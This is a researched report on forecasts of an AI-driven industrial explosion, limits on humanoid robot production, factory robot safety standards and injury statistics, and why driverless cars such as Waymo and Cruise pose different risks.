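The first stage is AI-directed human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI system tells them what to do next, spots wasted effort and coordinates large projects. This stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could come soon after AI automates office work. The authors expect it to raise physical output about tenfold. They estimate that individual workers become twice as productive, better planning makes firms three times as productive, and former office workers double the physical workforce. Multiplying these gains gives a twelvefold increase, which they round down.

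Studies have measured that the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. It is a guess that AI could bring every worker and firm up to the top level. Multiplying the two gains is also a guess, since top firms are productive partly because they have good workers. Binder is much more cautious about the same kind of evidence. He starts from plants near the top of their industry, which get about 50% more from their inputs than the average plant, and assumes that better management and similar improvements could close only a third of the gap. Replacing the threefold gain with the resulting gain of about 17% would reduce the total from twelvefold to less than fivefold. Even that leaves out the extra equipment that a doubled workforce would need.

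In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories can build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. The first starts from the value that American manufacturing added in 2022, which was a little under half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, the sector would need about two years to produce as much capital as it had. (This ignores wear and compounding, but the two nearly cancel. With wear of 10% a year, the one-good formula gives 1.8 years.) They then shorten the estimate to a year or less, because robots work at night and AI would manage the plants better. The second starts from how fast a humanoid would pay for itself, about five months, and lengthens that because new factories cost more than existing ones and take time to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar payback arithmetic but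 treats the result as a soft lower bound on growth, since outside investors could fund new robots faster than the robots' own earnings would.

The two-year figure is therefore close to the data, while the adjustments rest on judgement. The paper's own estimate varies from "on the order of a year" in the main text to a few years in the appendix.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Small things such as bacteria can reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar think industry would eventually exploit this. Nobody has built such machines, so this stage is conjecture.

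The argument that robot numbers could go from doubling yearly to doubling weekly or daily relies on learning curves, the tendency of costs to fall as production doubles. Costs halve after about three doublings in the economy as a whole, and after one to ten in most of the industries the paper lists. The paper assumes one to five for robots, and that halving their cost doubles their growth rate. It also calculates that 5% of incoming sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, each using as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times as many as people had ever built, so reaching it would take about thirty doublings of production. On these assumptions, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive one.

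An answer of less than a second is a sign that the method is being used outside the range where it works. Davidson and Hadshar instead take days or weeks as the limit, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

The learning curves are based on real data, but extrapolating them over thirty doublings is unreliable. The billionfold increase also comes from counting humanoids, which barely existed at the start. Growth also needs power stations, smelters and machine tools, and the world has already built a great many of those. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this problem, and elsewhere in the note they estimate that energy use could grow to 1,000 to 10,000 times its present level, which allows 10 to 13 doublings. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to between two and a half and five weeks. If they halve every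 five, it falls only to two or three months.

Cheap machines would also have to go into service quickly. The next table shows the results of the one-good formula with and without a six-month delay.

| Machinery needed per unit of yearly output | Doubling time if machines work at once | If they take six months to start work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 16 months |
| 0.1 | 1 month | 3.5 months |
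| 0.01 | 3 days | 7 weeks |

When the delay is included, making machinery a hundred times cheaper speeds up growth only about ten times. Industry could double every few days only if it could also build and start up a factory in days, and learning curves for robot prices don't show that it could.

### How many robots people could build by 2030

Before robots can build robots in any numbers, people have to build the first few million. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked how quickly they could do it. They assumed that ordinary engineers and factory workers ran the expansion, and mostly set aside any help from the robots themselves. They started from these estimates of 2025 production:

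| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable because it starts from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière therefore imagined that robots suddenly became good at most manual work at the end of 2027, and looked for precedents for such a surge in demand. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in tank output from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but the industry still took four years to establish, with government funding. Artillery shell output in the United States and the European Union was flat before Russia's invasion of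 Ukraine, then grew 1.7-fold a year. From the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière estimated that production would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Accounting for what a factory needs lowered the estimates. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car factory can be converted in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which is feasible.

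Gears are a tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but weakly, so a robot's joints need precision gears, called reducers, to turn speed into force. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, the kind that carries the load in a thigh, and the world makes about three million a year. That is enough for only 500,000 robots, even if all of them went into humanoids. Tesla's target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week would need twice that supply if each one also needed six. Cameras, batteries and wiring are nowhere near such a limit.

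Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, as making chips does, and Chinese suppliers are expanding fast. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is "clearly achievable" after such a surge. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. If makers settle on hands as complicated as Tesla's, with about 50 motorised joints each, the need for reducers could triple.

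If each humanoid replaced four workers, as Binder assumes, three million would do the work of about 12 million of the world's three billion workers. If they performed like a Digit at half speed, they would do the work of fewer than 5 million. Binder's own model passes 20 million robots after about four years. He nevertheless treats the Epoch study as a check on that model and finds the two "broadly comparable", but he uses the study's optimistic range of 5 to 15 million robots a year. With the production that the study describes as clearly achievable, his robot economy would start several years later.

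The two studies mostly describe different periods, and the model in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) offers a way to connect them. It compares the production that robots make possible with what human-run industry would make anyway. While that ratio is far below 1, as it still is in 2026, robots exist only because people keep building them. As it rises towards 1, robots speed up production without being its main source. Above 1, robots can sustain their own numbers, but growth may not be explosive, because the population levels off if each additional robot adds less than the one before.

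### Objections and replies

Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview with Binder in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder's growth rates apply only if AI becomes able to do all of people's cognitive work.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that most accounts of fast progress never specify what has to be solved in robotics, and that intelligence is only part of it. Binder replies that the machinery is already good enough and lacks only a competent controller. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with a two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch. These examples are good evidence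 that crude hands can do skilled work, but they don't show how soon software will replace the person at the controls. The language models that Anthropic tested were very poor at steering a robot directly.

Some tasks may resist automation for longer than others. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Jones and Tonetti get a rise of only 3.6 times from a similar assumption because they keep the amount of human work on the remaining tasks fixed. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether people can retrain for the remaining tasks, such as an accountant learning to do wiring in cramped spaces. It also depends on which tasks remain. People could go on babysitting and singing without slowing the growth in machines, but growth would slow if every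 new power station required a job that only people could do. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings, and Binder is relying on engineers to automate the last tasks in that time.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a more theoretical objection, that such models depend on output rising in exact proportion to capital. If output rises with capital to the power α, and α is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and the explosion eventually fades. This is correct, but the fading can take a long time. In the one-good economy with α = 0.9, growth falls from 70% to 30% a year only after capital has grown a thousandfold. With α = 0.7, it falls that far after capital has grown tenfold. The objection is therefore serious if returns diminish quickly, which would most likely happen because materials or energy ran short.

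Binder has looked at these in detail. As miners turned to poorer ores, copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two or three times as much capital per tonne. But mining is such a small part of industry that this and more expensive iron would take only about two percentage points off annual growth. Oil is a real limit, because what remains could not build five times today's stock of capital. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18. That calculation gives the solar plants only four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who said this is far too little. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong also suggested that chip factories would be a bottleneck, since they take years to build and depend on very specialised suppliers. Binder doubts it because chips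 are a small share of the capital required, but he concedes that he hasn't investigated closely and that a broad industry category could hide the problem. The reducers seem to be a reason for concern, because they are also a tiny part of industry and they limit humanoid production more than anything else.

Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Demand isn't much of an obstacle for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Later growth would need other sources of demand, which could include arms races and grand national projects, but then the forecast would depend on what governments want as well as on what machines can do.

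Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which he notes is small compared with the uncertainty over when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. He thinks regulation would have to be worldwide to stop an explosion, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. But his growth rates are for a large economy that can make nearly everything itself. A small country that welcomed robots would have to import its chips, gears and machine tools, and the few countries that make them could refuse to sell. A handful of governments could therefore slow growth considerably in the early years if they agreed to, though each would give up the same profits that attract other countries.

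## How factories protect people from robots

Many factory robots are strong enough to kill a person with an ordinary movement. They rarely do, because factories keep people out of reach while the robot is moving or stop it when somebody comes close. This protection comes mostly from the factory rather than the robot's program, so people may lose it when robots work elsewhere.

### From the first plan to the padlock

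Engineers call a robot, its equipment and the guarded area around them a cell. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, explains in its manual for inspectors how to make one safe. The process starts with a risk assessment. A team, ideally including the robot's users, lists every task anyone will do in the cell, even changing an overhead light bulb, and the ways each task could hurt them. Two identical robots need separate assessments, because one may stand next to a wall and its arm could crush somebody against it. The team designs out the dangers it can, guards against the others, and relies on training, signs and hard hats only for what remains.

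Factories usually put a fence around a robot to keep people beyond the arm's reach. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Closing the gate shouldn't restart the robot. Somebody has to check that the fenced area is empty and press a reset button outside it.

A fence gets in the way where goods have to pass in and out, so factories often protect these openings with a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when anything interrupts one. A laser scanner does the same for an area of floor. Engineers can mute a light curtain, which means switching it off for part of the robot's cycle, to let a pallet through. If they time this badly, a person can also walk through without stopping the robot.

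Every cell also has emergency stop buttons. These help only if somebody notices the danger and can reach a button, so they are a backup for the guards.

Workers are harder to protect during maintenance because they have to go inside the guarded area. The main precaution is lockout, in which the worker switches off the power, padlocks the switch and keeps the key. The worker must also release any compressed air or loaded springs and support any arm that could drop. A padlock would have prevented an accident that OSHA describes, in which somebody knocked a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand.

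Some jobs, such as teaching the robot a new path, must be done with the power on. For these, the worker puts the robot in manual mode, which limits its speed to 250 millimetres a second, about a sixth of walking pace. The worker also holds a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might.

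### Why the robot's program hardly matters

The interlock, the light curtain and the speed limit are safety functions, separate mechanisms whose only purpose is to prevent harm. When something interrupts a light curtain's beam, a safety circuit stops the motors, regardless of the program's commands. The light curtain doesn't need to recognise a person or predict where the arm will go. The circuit would stop the robot even if the program contained a serious mistake or the robot ran on a learned model that nobody fully understands.

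This depends on the robot having a safe state, a condition it can enter at any moment without causing harm. For a factory arm, the safe state is standing still. An arm that stops halfway along a weld may ruin a car door, but it won't hurt anybody. Engineers can therefore design the circuit to stop the robot whenever there is doubt, including when a wire in the light curtain breaks. If the alarm is false, the factory loses only some production.

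A stopped robot can still hurt someone. A gripper that loses power may drop its load, and a robot that stops while pinning someone against a post keeps them pinned. Engineers use brakes and grippers that hold without power, and leave enough space around the arm for a person to escape. These problems are much easier to solve than making every movement safe.

### How often a safety function may fail

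Safety functions can also fail. A relay that sticks open stops the robot unnecessarily, which is annoying but harmless, while one that sticks closed may let the robot keep moving after someone opens the gate. Engineers call this a dangerous failure, and the standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often such failures may happen.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time between them |
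|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Engineers establish level d by calculating the rate of dangerous failures from the design and the known failure rates of its parts. Watching one machine would take too long. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million per hour, they would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years. Engineers often use two independent channels, so that one broken relay doesn't disable the safety function. The calculation is feasible because a safety function has few parts and does something simple.

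Robot controllers are far less reliable than this. A warehouse arm that handles 99.9% of items correctly and picks 500 an hour makes a mistake every two hours. Most of these mistakes are harmless, so the comparison with level d is not exact. But with a fence, the factory can use the arm without first proving that its mistakes are harmless.

A dangerous failure also can't injure anyone until somebody relies on the broken function, which makes regular testing important. If each of the world's five million factory robots ran for 4,000 hours a year and had one safety function at level d, between 2,000 and 20,000 of those functions would fail dangerously each year. Inspectors would need to find the faults before somebody opened a gate and walked in.

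### What the 2025 standard requires

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was thoroughly revised in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, explains that the 2011 edition generally required level d for safety-related controls, while the new edition sets a default level for almost every conceivable safety function. The manual-mode speed limit and the protective stop triggered by a gate or light curtain need level d, but the emergency stop needs only level c. Designers can choose a different level if they justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

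The new edition also creates a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, which usually need only level b. The edition requires a normal stop for times such as the end of a shift, partly so that workers don't use the emergency button then. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* lists cybersecurity among the additions, to the extent that it affects safety. An intruder who could change a robot's speed limit could remove that protection even with the fence in place.

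Since 7 September 2026, EU authorities have presumed that manufacturers who follow the standard meet the legal safety requirements it covers. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* gives spring 2027 as the expected withdrawal date for the 2011 edition and reports that every robot manufacturer still has gaps to close. The United States has no federal regulation specific to industrial robots. OSHA relies on its general machinery rules and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe, which it has cited in robot cases, according to an OSHA enforcement presentation.

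ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers only industrial settings. It excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid that folds laundry in somebody's home. Walking robots need further standards even in factories.

### Sharing a space without a fence

Some jobs need a person and a robot in the same place. One solution is to monitor the distance between them and stop the robot before they can touch. The minimum distance is

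S = v_p (t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + b,

plus allowances for error and reach. Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_b the time the robot takes to brake, and b the distance it covers while braking.

Suppose a person and a robot move towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres a second and the robot at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while braking. Together they cover 0.89 metres, most of it walked by the person.

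A scanner near the floor detects legs, but an outstretched hand may be much closer to the robot. Designers commonly add at least 0.85 metres to the required distance to allow for this, which nearly doubles it. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, so a slow vision system needs much more floor space.

Slowing the robot shortens the basic distance considerably. With the same braking force, the distance is 0.31 metres at 0.25 metres per second and 1.92 metres at 2 metres per second. Many installations therefore slow the robot when somebody approaches and stop it only if the person comes closer.

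The other solution is to allow contact but make it too weak to injure. The rules for this first appeared in ISO/TS 15066 and are now part of the new ISO 10218. They limit force and pressure, with different limits for different parts of the body. They also distinguish between a robot that pushes a free arm aside and one that clamps a hand against a table, since the clamped hand can't move away. OSHA's manual says that the limits are intended to prevent pain as well as injury, and that designers should prevent contact with the face, temples and throat altogether.

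*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a working robot that engineers checked against energy limits for contact with a person's hands (0.49 joules), arms (1.3 to 1.5) and torso (1.6). The hand limit is about the energy of a one-kilogram bag that has fallen five centimetres. The engineers also kept the gripper between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, where it was unlikely to hit anybody's head or legs.

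Such limits explain why robots that share a workspace with people tend to be slow and lift little. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. If all the energy of a moving arm and its load counts towards the limit for hands, an arm and load weighing four kilograms together can move at about half a metre per second, while 16 kilograms can move at only about a quarter of a metre per second.

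Even a weak robot arm can injure someone if it holds a sharp tool. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight robot with screwdrivers, knives and needles on materials such as lamb tissue. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. A blade concentrates even a small force on a tiny area. An employer therefore has to assess the arm, the tool and the load together, and cannot rely much on the arm being labelled "collaborative".

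### Who gets killed, and when

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years by searching the official census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then reading each case. That is fewer than the number of people who die on US roads in an average day. Thirty-four involved stationary robots, and in 32 cases the robot hit or crushed the victim while moving under its own power.

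At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The records of 17 of these deaths describe the work, and in 12 of them the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Such jobs may take only a minute and hold up production, so workers may be tempted to skip the padlock that keeps the power off. OSHA lists time pressure and overfamiliarity among the causes of robot accidents.

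The number of deaths barely changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over roughly the same period, annual worldwide installations of industrial robots grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, although Layne didn't calculate a rate and thinks the keyword search missed some cases. Researchers at the same government institute, NIOSH, had earlier counted at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. That is about 50% more than Layne's 41, in a shorter period, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a robot death.

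More recent records are also incomplete, but they include nonfatal injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, nearly all in manufacturing.

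Deaths during inspection and repair continue. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026) describes an agency worker in Japan who leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig in June 2025 to check the equipment. The robot crushed the worker, who died the following January. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include an employee whom a robot arm crushed in February 2024. (They also include a death from natural causes, because somebody had filed it under the keyword "robot".)

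### The death in Goseong

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man in his 40s and pressed him against a conveyor belt. The man, who worked for a company that installs such robots, died of head and chest injuries. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets, and the Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) relayed early reports that it had failed to tell the man from a box.

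The police gave a different account in the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. An investigator said the machine had no advanced AI and simply moved boxes. Security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the robot. If so, the sensor worked as intended, because it detected a real box.

The protection failed because a person could stand within reach while the robot was ready to move at working speed. It is unclear from the reports whether the cell lacked a suitable guard or somebody had bypassed it. OSHA's manual requires either a power lockout or manual mode for such an inspection. In manual mode, the robot would have moved slowly, and only while the man held the switch. The ability to recognise people might have prevented the accident, but a working interlock would have stopped the robot without it.

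OSHA describes a very similar accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot struck the worker.

### Whether robots make work safer overall

Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used workplace injury records to compare US commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. An earlier version put the reduction at 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no effect in industries less exposed to robots. This pattern makes it more likely that robots caused the reduction. But the areas more exposed to robots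 also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems, so the overall effect on health may be worse than the injury figures suggest.

Studies elsewhere also mostly link robots to safer work. IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* links greater use of robots in European industries between 2011 and 2019 to a 4.3% lower death rate and a 3.2% lower injury rate. IFR represents robot makers, but *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites independent research that found fewer workplace accidents in Italy and fewer compensation claims in South Korea. It also cites a Norwegian study in which robots increased sick leave, with injuries concentrated among technical maintenance staff. The Norwegian result fits Layne's findings: robots can make a factory safer on average while increasing the danger for the people who repair them.

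The evidence from Amazon's warehouses is more disputed. In 2020 the investigative outlet Reveal examined internal records from more than 150 of them and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Reveal's explanation was that workers supplied by robots had to handle up to 400 items an hour, compared with about 100 in traditional warehouses (Carrier Management, 2020). Amazon objected to Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the generous time it gives workers to recover inflated the figures. It later reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer injuries causing time off than its other sites, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023).

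These are raw comparisons, and warehouses with robots may differ from the others in size, age and the goods they handle. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) made a more careful statistical comparison and associated robots with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. It attributed the increase at least partly to the faster pace. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused people to miss work, while non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025).

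This result helps explain how both sides could find support in the records. If non-severe injuries make up more than about a third of the total at a traditional warehouse, a 77% rise in them outweighs a 40% fall in severe ones, so the total rises even though fewer people are badly hurt. The result doesn't explain Amazon's lower total for 2022, which may reflect changes in its warehouses or differences between the sites. Fences and scanners can't prevent strain injuries, because these happen without the robot touching the worker. To prevent them, employers would have to lower the quota or vary the work.

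### The missing hours

Measuring the danger of working near a robot requires dividing injuries by the hours people spend near robots, but employers and regulators rarely count those hours. The 41 deaths Layne counted amount to about 1.6 a year. If the equivalent of 200,000 Americans worked full time near robots, that would be 0.8 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, well below the average of roughly 3.5 for all American jobs. If the equivalent of 20,000 did, the rate would be about eight, more than twice the average.

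The number of injuries is also uncertain. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that official databases miss up to 70% of work injuries, and notes that little data breaks injuries down by what the worker was doing. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* reports that investigators still search for robot cases by keyword because no standard classification exists.

Dividing injuries by robots' working hours can understate the risk to technicians. A fenced arm might run for 6,000 hours a year while technicians spend 20 hours inside its cell. If people can be hurt only during those 20 hours, using the robot's hours makes the technicians' work look 300 times safer than it is. Interlocked gates already detect each entry, so factories could start to measure technicians' time inside by recording when somebody goes in and when the robot restarts.

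## Why a driverless vehicle on a public road poses a different risk

A factory can protect people from a robot that nobody fully understands, because it controls who comes near the machine and can stop it at any moment. The operator of a driverless car has much less control. Strangers step into the road without warning, and a car that stops in the wrong place may cause a crash or block an ambulance. The driving software therefore has to prevent most of the harm that fences and light curtains prevent in a factory.

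The table compares a light factory arm with an ordinary car. The regulators are American.

| | Robot arm in a factory | Driverless car on a public road |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | Workers, who have training and know the robot is there | Passengers, who chose the ride, and everyone nearby, who did not |
| Control over the surroundings | The employer decides the layout and who may enter | The operator chooses the roads and hours, but not who else uses them |
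| Energy of an impact | About 10 joules (20 kg at 1 metre a second) | About 190,000 joules (two tonnes at 50 km/h) |
| Variety of situations | Small, because the factory repeats the same job | Very large, and it grows with each new city |
| Whether stopping is safe | Nearly always | It depends on the place and on who is nearby |
| Separate safety function | Can stop the arm whatever the program commands | Can brake, but can't tell whether the car should then stay or move |
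| Regulator | OSHA, mainly through the employer's duties | A federal agency for the vehicle, and states for permission to operate |

The car carries about 19,000 times as much energy as the arm. Its weight accounts for a factor of 100 and its speed for the rest. The gap is smaller for big factory robots. An arm and load that together weigh 200 kilograms and move at two metres a second carry 400 joules, about a five-hundredth of the car's energy. The robot's motors can also keep pushing after contact.

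The difference in consent is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. A worker who needs the wage may have little choice about working near a robot. But the worker at least knows about the danger and can learn to avoid it, while a pedestrian has not agreed to the risk at all.

### Limits on where the car may drive

Operators limit the range of situations a vehicle faces by setting an operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and hours it is designed to handle. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had allowed its cars onto freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Either an operator or a regulator can shrink the domain when something goes wrong.

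The domain is the closest thing a road operator has to a fence, but it only confines the car and doesn't control what else happens in the area. A familiar street can flood, a road crew can close a lane, and a police officer can wave traffic through a red light. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle as the company expands. A factory can usually rule out a new situation by changing the building, but a car company has to update the software to handle it or stop driving there.

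### Why stopping can do harm

On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down at a junction on Bayshore Boulevard, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Waymo had tracked the storm and already reduced the number of cars on the road, but some were in the water by the time it paused the whole service at about 11 a.m.

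Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo cars also blocked traffic in the same city over the Fourth of July holiday, this time because they ran out of charge rather than because of a storm. One car drove over a lit firework and caught fire, according to the same report.

A stalled car is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street, but on a freeway other drivers may not be able to avoid it. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard travels just over 100 metres before stopping. If a hill hides the stalled car until it is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve. A stopped car can also hold up a fire engine, or leave its passengers in rising water or on a railway crossing.

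A light curtain works in a factory because stopping the machine is always the right response. Stopping is often right for a driverless car too, and an operator can program the car to do it, but the operator can't decide in advance that it is always right. On a road, someone or something has to work out whether to stop, keep going or pull over, and that requires an accurate picture of what surrounds the car.

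### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street because its software had an incorrect model of the situation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green and both cars moved off. A woman then began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. While she was in the robotaxi's lane, it sped up by about 8 mph because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared that lane but had to stop in the Nissan's because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph and knocked her back into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

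At that moment she was about 6.5 metres in front of the robotaxi, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. The investigators calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking at once. Stopping from that speed under hard braking takes a little over four metres, so the car had roughly a quarter of a second to react. A human driver could not have reacted that quickly. But Koopman points out that the industry's case for driverless cars relies partly on superhuman reactions, and the robotaxi had barely slowed when it hit her.

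A Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian and stopped. It had lost track of her as a pedestrian, and its collision detector wrongly registered a side impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over towards the kerb. The manoeuvre was meant to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes another crash less likely. As the car moved, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

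Simple checks worked better than complicated ones. The car braked before the impact because something occupied the road ahead, even though the software could no longer identify it as a person. It stopped dragging her because a slipping wheel triggered a restricted mode that slowed it to a halt. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for 100 feet. Like a light curtain, neither check needed to recognise her. Pulling over safely did require locating her, and for that the car used the same faulty model of its surroundings as for the rest of the driving.

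In factories, a robot stays still after a protective stop until somebody has checked the area and pressed a reset button outside it. A rule like this would have prevented the dragging. Cruise had remote staff who could have done something similar, but although they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision, even if it blocks the road. He suspects that Cruise's designers were reacting to heavy criticism of earlier incidents in which its cars had got stuck and blocked streets. If so, pressure to avoid blocking traffic contributed to the dragging.

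He also argues that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early. A safety driver is the closest thing a car on the road has to a separate safety function, because the driver can override the software and judge whether to stop or move. But a company that employs a safety driver in every car saves no money on drivers.

Cruise then failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging by the time it met officials the next day, yet its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. Public statistics on driverless cars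 depend largely on operators' own crash reports, so omissions like this make them less reliable.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

A company might try to show that its car is safe by driving it a long way without killing anyone. If the car causes F deaths per mile on average, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, the company needs a distance so long that a car with rate F would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death. That gives

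n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F.

American drivers overall had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless vehicles would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This calculation uses the same rule that gave three million hours for a safety function at level d. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

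That is the minimum, because a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below the human one, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer car would need even more miles because it would have fatal crashes less often. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

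Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance that RAND specified. It drove them while carrying the public in thousands of cars, so its evidence on deaths has come after the cars were in public use, as RAND predicted. Waymo still considers this too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths and doesn't report deaths separately.

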